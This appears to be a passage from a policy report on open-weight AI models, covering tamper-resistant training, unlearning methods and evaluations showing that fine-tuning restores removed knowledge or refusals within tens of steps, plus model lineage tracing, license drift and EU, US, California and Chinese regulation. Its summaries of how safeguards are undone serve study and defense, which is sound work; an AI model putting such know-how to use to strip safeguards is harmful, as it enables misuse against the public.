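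Another approach is to let the model learn the subject but confine the knowledge to certain weights, which the developer deletes before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried this with Spanish and with biology articles from Wikipedia, in models of at most 254 million parameters. The researchers expect that, as with filtering, the model could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

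### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering requires a new pre-training run, so many researchers have looked for defenses that a developer can add to a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best known, called TAR. It rehearses the attack:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard.
2. Make a temporary copy and fine-tune it for a few steps, as an attacker would.
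3. Check how much of the dangerous ability the copy has regained, and calculate how to change the safeguarded model so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Calculate a second change that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, apply both, and repeat with another simulated attack.

Training minimizes

λ₁·E[R(attack(θ))] + λ₂·K(θ)

where R is high if the attacked copy has regained the ability, K is high if the model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The choice of R turned out to matter. When it simply rewarded errors by the copy, the model learned to resist the first few steps of an attack and then gave way. Rewarding uncertainty about the next token worked for the whole simulated attack.

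Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it could withstand hundreds of steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later found, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), that a model protected by TAR regained the knowledge after about 66 steps in the worst case. Such differences are common. Casper and colleagues observe that a defense's inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while tests by others put the best training-based defenses at several hundred steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) warned that policymakers were starting to see durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open weights, and that only rigorous tests could keep their expectations realistic.

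Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on a broad class of defenses that reshape the weights so that the model gives the same answers but any further training has to proceed in tiny steps. A modifier who knows enough about the defense can restore normal training speed with only a proportional increase in the model's size. The version they built also slows training on every kind of data, so it would hinder harmless changes, such as teaching the model Portuguese, as much as harmful ones. They suggest using such methods to prevent accidents rather than to stop a determined attacker.

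### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to delete a subject from a model that already knows it. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning or RMU, fine-tunes the model to minimize

‖h(x₁) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x₂) − h₀(x₂)‖²

Here h(x) is the list of numbers in one of the model's layers when it processes the text x, and h₀(x) is the same list in the original model. The first term pushes the numbers for a dangerous text x₁ toward a fixed random direction u, scaled by c, so that later layers can't use them. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the numbers for an ordinary text x₂ as they were.

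Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight methods to the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They measured its knowledge of sensitive biology with four-option questions, so guessing would give 25%. The last column is a score out of 10 for conversation. Selected results:

| Method | Biology after unlearning | After the strongest tampering | Conversation |
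|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

The first two scores in each row show why unlearning can look successful in an ordinary test. Circuit breaking and ELM reduced the model to guessing while barely affecting its ability to converse, but Che and colleagues could undo the leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. TAR met the second condition above by keeping most of the knowledge out, but failed the first because the model could barely hold a conversation.

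Rosati and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with nine methods, including several from the earlier comparison. In the fastest attacks, the models scored above 60% again after 20 to 66 steps.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports, based on earlier tests, that these methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. Proud and Fram found the same with harmless facts. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse a set of geography questions, and it refused all 159. But when it had to judge a list of candidate answers, it still picked the right one 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model.

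They also tried to remove the ability to program in Perl while keeping Python and Bash. Changing many layers at once was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, and other runs damaged Bash before they had removed enough Perl. Changing a single layer left the other languages intact in all five runs, but the model then regained at least half of its lost Perl ability from eight examples.

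Even the file format can weaken unlearning. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and publish 16-bit ones, which rounds away small changes. For a weight of 0.0123, the neighboring 16-bit values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00002 disappears. In two of Proud and Fram's runs, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved files than in the model during training. A developer who tests only the training version may publish a model that retains more of the unlearned material than the tests indicated.

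Newer methods do better, but the tests have been easy. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) took two copies of Zephyr that had undergone unlearning and retrained them on 60 examples of sensitive biology, far fewer than an attacker could use. The copy with a standard defense then answered 63% of the test questions correctly, and the copy with the new defense answered 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another improvement, but it warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee and advises them to add audits, access controls and monitoring. Developers mostly can't use access controls or monitoring once they have published a model's weights.

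Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning by itself can't yet support a safety case for an open-weight model. Their results and the two comparisons of unlearning methods justify that conclusion.

### Can a model keep refusing?

Many defenses try to protect a model's refusals without changing its knowledge. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or useless answer, to 1, for specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit excluded attacks that made a model agree to everything but left it too damaged to help. In one attack without this limit, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to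 18%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 in the worst case, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defenses. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it cut the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% even before any attack. The team also applied seven defenses to three of the undefended models, Qwen3-8B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. No combination withstood all the attacks and stayed useful.

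Some defenses did help against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defense called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. An honest developer whose training data contain a few harmful examples is much like this weak attacker, so the defense could be worth adding even though it fails against a determined attacker.

Developers of open-weight models rarely publish tests like these. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers had thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

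### Controlling access instead

Since safeguards inside the weights are weak, developers also consider controlling how people get the model. In a staged release, a few testers or the customers of a hosted service use the model before the developer publishes the weights. If the testers find a serious problem, the developer can still retrain the model or cancel the release.

Staged release can improve feedback because reports arrive while the developer can still act on them. Moonshot already gives hosting companies early versions for this reason. But a developer can only invite people it has heard of, and would probably have missed the pseudonymous Reddit user who worked out NTK-aware scaling with no computing budget. Waiting also makes a model less competitive. Two more months of testing would have nearly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag behind the best closed models.

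Technical forms of partial access are less practical. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, but generating each token then requires sending data back and forth, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encryption that lets people run a model without seeing its weights works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues.

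Withholding only the most capable models would damage the feedback loops less, since most derivatives are built on small models. Outsiders could not build products like Cursor's Composer on the withheld models, or examine them without the developer's cooperation. Withholding a model would also do little for public safety if another laboratory released an equally capable one.

A developer can also publish a separate classifier, like WildGuard, to check requests and answers. This puts almost no burden on outsiders, but it offers no protection against someone who runs the model on their own computer without the classifier.

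Offering fine-tuning as a monitored service gives the developer the most control short of keeping the model closed. Customers send their data, and the developer trains the model and keeps the weights on its own servers. The developer can screen the data, limit how training changes the model, test the result and cut off customers who misuse it. Hossain and colleagues note that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control. But data that pass the screening can still produce a harmful model.

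Casper and colleagues suggest using such a service as a temporary stage before an open release. During this stage, the developer would leave the training data unrestricted to see what people are likely to do once they have the weights.

Through a monitored service, the developer sees every data set and every failed attempt, which it never does with downloads. But customers can change only what the service allows, which limits the feedback they can provide. Developing YaRN required changing how the model represents word order, and the volunteers who make GGUF files need the weights themselves. A hospital may also be unable to send its records to another company.

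Filtering also hinders honest users. A vaccine laboratory that starts from a filtered model has to collect the missing material and retrain the model, as an attacker would. It can also put its own papers in the prompt, so the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found is useful to legitimate researchers. They suggest that a company running a closed model could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A developer could offer the same service alongside an open release of the filtered weights, but the biologists who used it would have to show the developer what they were working on.

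## Can a modified model be traced, and who answers for it?

Anyone can trace a derivative back to its original if every publisher along the way named the model they started from. Among popular text-generation models, about a third of derivatives lack that information, and license terms often disappear too. Even when everyone involved is known, European law makes very few modifiers responsible for the models they publish. The United States is still debating whether to restrict open models at all.

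### How researchers build a family tree

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face Hub:

1. They downloaded each model's metadata, the short structured text that contains its tags, license, languages and date.
2. They read the base-model tags to find each model's parent.
3. They drew an arrow from each parent to its child. Models that arrows connect, directly or through others, form a family.

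IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has a family of 147 models. Eighteen were made directly from the original, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, but the family still spans five generations.

The researchers then measured how closely relatives resemble each other, using the metadata rather than the weights. They counted the terms in each model's metadata and gave rare terms more weight, so that each model became a list of numbers. The similarity of two lists u and v is

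u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if the models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. Relatives scored well above random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random changes would make sibling models less similar to each other than to their parent, which is the opposite of the observed pattern. Suppose a parent has ten tags and each child changes two at random. Each child shares eight tags with the parent, but the two children share only about 6.4 with each other (10 × 0.8 × 0.8). If both children instead change the same two tags in the same way, they share all ten with each other and eight with the parent. People who fine-tune a model therefore seem to change its metadata in similar ways.

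Training libraries probably explain much of this, because they fill in tags and model cards automatically. About 30% of derivatives have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". The result is better evidence of how people document models than of what the models can do.

Model cards also tend to get shorter when a model is modified. The parent's card is on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. A developer who reads only the child's card may miss the laboratory's warnings about the original model.

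### What publishers leave out

These trees contain only the relationships that publishers declared. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on the Hub. Publishers named a base model for 29.6% of them and training data for 7.1%. Many of the models with no named base may be originals, so these counts don't show how many derivatives are missing from the trees.

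Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, checked this by hand. They sampled 378 models from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models and looked at five kinds of information. The table shows how often publishers left out four of them:

| Information | Missing |
|---|---|
| Test scores | 82.8% |
| Training data, where relevant | 76.8% |
| Prompt template, where relevant | 33.8% |
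| License | 28.3% |

The fifth was the parent model. Of the 378 models, 363 (96%) had something missing or wrong in at least one field. That figure applies to popular text generators, not the 1.82 million models that Chen and colleagues collected for the rest of their study. It also makes the documentation look worse than it is, since a model counts as deficient even if it lacks only published test scores.

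The results on parents matter more for tracing. Of the 177 models tagged with a parent, only five were tagged wrongly. But 79 of the 201 models with no parent tag were also derivatives, including Google's own instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B. The tags correctly identified 172 of 251 derivatives, or 68.5%. If publishers recorded each link with that probability, independently of the others, an investigator could follow a three-link chain back to the original only 32% of the time.

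Deletions also make some models harder to trace. In an average week in the spring of 2025, 6,190 models disappeared from the Hub. Of these, 127 had derivatives, and their removal left 528 models that nobody could trace through the Hub's records.

### Finding a parent without its tag

Some missing information can be recovered from a model's other files. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used the configuration file, which most programs need to load a model. They found that people who make derivatives tend to remove general settings, such as the temperature, and add settings for a particular task. A classifier trained on these patterns and the repository's tags correctly identified the model's type 97.7% of the time.

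The same method can suggest a missing license, but the classifier's suggestion is only a guess at which one the rights holder meant to choose. It gives nobody any rights, because only the rights holder can grant a license.

The weights provide stronger evidence of which model another was derived from. Suppose someone adds a rank-16 adapter to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Apart from rounding, the difference between the new matrix and the original has only 16 independent directions. Two separately trained models would normally differ in all 4,096. A dishonest publisher can weaken this evidence by deleting some weights or fine-tuning the model several more times.

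Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test for such cases. It also covers false claims of parentage, in which someone takes credit for another person's model. The test constructs a third model with the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_P is the supposed parent, θ_C is the supposed child and θ₀ holds the values from which the parent's training began. An examiner gives all three models the same inputs and converts their responses into lists of numbers. If the child really descends from the parent, the child's list plus the third model's list should come close to the parent's. The weights themselves add up whatever the child is, because of how the third model is defined, so the evidence comes entirely from the responses.

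Shang and colleagues report reliable results on language models, image generators and classifiers. They prove that a true child must pass the test, but not that only true children can pass. The examiner also needs the parent's starting weights, which laboratories rarely publish, and the suspected model's weights, which may require a court order if that model is closed. The test doesn't detect distillation, so it couldn't settle the accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs.

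### Licenses that change along the way

Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different license, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma license, for instance, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different license, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use in this way.

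A company can put a new license on its own model, so not every license change breaks the original terms. But a hobbyist who modifies a Google model can't remove Google's terms by tagging it with a different license, and anyone who relies on that tag may break terms they have never seen. Ajibode and colleagues found incompatible terms in 34.8% of the license patterns they could observe, and in 36.8% after filling in missing licenses. The most common conflict was a non-commercial model with a descendant licensed for commercial use.

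Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced licenses along 232,270 chains, each running from a data set to a model trained on it and then to a GitHub application that uses the model. Permissive licenses reached the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, while every type of license that imposes obligations did so less than 7% of the time. Licenses written for AI models, such as Llama's, usually disappeared at the last step. Of 321 applications that used the programming model StarCoder and had a known license, 314 dropped StarCoder's terms, which include restrictions on use.

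These figures probably overstate the number of violations. A programmer who publishes code under the MIT license licenses that code, and the model's own terms may still apply when the program downloads the model. Jewitt and colleagues also track license labels rather than the full legal text, and only a small minority of models declare their training data. Still, a user who sees only the application's license won't learn from it about the model's restrictions.

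Rights holders sometimes enforce their claims. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT license label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, after a court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. These cases involved valuable books with identifiable owners. Use restrictions are harder to enforce. To enforce a ban on surveillance, for example, a laboratory must first discover that someone is using its model for that purpose on a private server. Choksi and colleagues warn that such restrictions can become "governance theater", which protects the publisher from liability but does little about the harm.

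### When a modifier becomes responsible in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the company that develops a model and brings it to the European market. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, sound, images or video. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may count as a systemic risk, which brings additional duties.

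Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original's training computation, fixed thresholds apply instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

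Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the original training, the threshold and a typical fine-tune on 100 million tokens come to:

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

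The fine-tune uses about 1/50,000 of the computation needed to reach the threshold. On a graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second, it would take about 27 hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 152 years. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and that even then their duties cover only the modification. The threshold applies only to outsiders. If the original laboratory fine-tunes its own model, the result legally remains the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

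Cursor's Composer 2.5 looks like one of the exceptions. Cursor estimates that its own training accounted for 85% of the model's total training computation, more than five times as much as the original training of Kimi. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor would count as a provider under the one-third test.

This test spares hobbyists and small companies much paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger. O'Brien and colleagues restored filtered biology knowledge with roughly 1/600 of the threshold amount of computation, and merging models requires no training at all. Because the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could still argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, though few readers of the FAQ would expect it to.

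The fixed thresholds can miss strong original models too. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both fall below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so computation alone wouldn't put them in that class. The Commission can still put a model there using other criteria.

### What the EU can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its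 first formal requests for information on August 24.

Companies that build on other companies' models now have a channel to complain about poor technical documentation, copyright policy or security, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service 第一财经. A laboratory could ignore such a complaint on the Hub, but a complaint made through this channel may lead a regulator to question the laboratory. However, providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. These models include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are among the most popular older models.

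Modifiers who stay below the one-third threshold must still follow the Act's other rules. Anyone who turns a derivative into a public chatbot must tell users they are talking to an AI. From December 2, 2026, the Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people who haven't consented. However little training the modification took, the ban applies to the kind of modified image generator that caused the best-documented harm from open weights.

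The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that added this ban, also delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. National regulators will need some of that time, because by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact for market supervision.

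### The American fight over Chinese models

In the United States, the argument is mainly about where a model comes from. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered several ways to discourage companies from using Chinese open models. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a license to deal with them. Another was an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all these plans.

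The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived them. Despite its accusations against Moonshot, the administration continued to defend open weights in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this position as a possible basis for action against Chinese companies alone. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

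In November, Reuters reported that Trump administration officials were considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The rule would apply to companies like Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Two House committee chairmen have also sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

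Such a rule would have to define when a derivative stops counting as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses a Qwen model that it says it has "substantially retrained". Composer 2.5 raises the same question. A company could also use a Chinese model unknowingly if it downloads an American fine-tune whose publisher left the base-model tag blank.

Closed laboratories lose business to open models, and one anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approach the administration every few months with an idea for banning open models. This commercial interest is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but the security concerns may still be valid.

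### Rules in California and China

California nearly made original developers responsible for derivatives of their models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the models nor their derivatives caused catastrophic harm. Responsibility would have passed to someone else only if they fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

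China's 2023 measures on generative AI put most duties on the company that offers a service to the public in mainland China, whether or not it trained the model. Under a 2024 technical standard, a service based on another company's model should use one already registered with the authorities. A Chinese company that runs a fine-tuned Qwen chatbot is therefore responsible for what the chatbot writes. These rules deal much less with developers who only upload weights for others to use, especially abroad.

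### What Hugging Face can do

Hugging Face can restrict or remove a model without waiting for a court. In 2022 a developer created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a language model on posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, known for its hateful content, and let it write thousands of posts there. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. Choksi and colleagues cite the case to show that misuse is hard to anticipate, since the harm may become clear only after people start using a model.

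Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove models just because someone has stripped out their refusals, since the thousands that 10a Labs found were still on the Hub in 2026. Researchers and defenders have legitimate uses for such models, but the policy also makes them easy to find for people with bad intentions.

Removing a parent model also makes its descendants harder to trace, because they stay online with nothing to connect them to their origin. Hugging Face could reduce this problem by keeping the page and its metadata after removing the weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that it also require every derivative to include a checksum of the parent's files, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes if they do. This would identify the exact version someone started from, but publishers could still avoid the requirement by presenting a derivative as an original.

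### Who should answer?

Suppose a laboratory releases a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals, a volunteer quantizes the result, and a criminal uses the quantized copy to write malware. The criminal is plainly responsible, and existing criminal law applies. But someone who ran the model at home is hard to catch, and a conviction doesn't undo the damage.

The hobbyist knew what the modification did, which is a good reason to hold modifiers responsible for safeguards they remove on purpose. But there are more than a thousand such publishers, and many probably use pseudonyms and couldn't pay damages. A lighter duty, to name the parent model and state which safeguards were removed, would barely burden honest publishers and would help everyone downstream, though it wouldn't stop malicious publishers.

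It seems unfair to hold the volunteer responsible for malware after a routine file conversion. But the largest accounts that publish compressed models could reasonably test whether their copies still refuse the requests that the original models refused. Someone would have to pay for this testing, and practitioners interviewed by Chen and colleagues said that testing for bias and security flaws already costs more than most users of these models can afford.

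The laboratory has the most money and knowledge, and it is the only party that can act before the weights are public. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. Those tests would be much more useful if they included hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, because the hobbyist's change is predictable. Holding the laboratory liable for everything that later happens to the model is harder to defend, because it no longer controls the weights and its safest response would be to stop publishing them.

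A duty to test before release is the best of these options, but it depends on jurisdiction. American officials can't easily make a laboratory in Beijing submit to tests. A person familiar with the White House discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that." This helps explain why American proposals repeatedly focus on the companies that host or use Chinese models, which American law can reach. Hosts can check a model's license and declared parent, and they can cut off abusive customers. But they can't guarantee that the weights contain no backdoor, and strict liability would push them to drop Chinese models. People could still download the weights and run them privately, which is why Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as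 nearly impossible to enforce.
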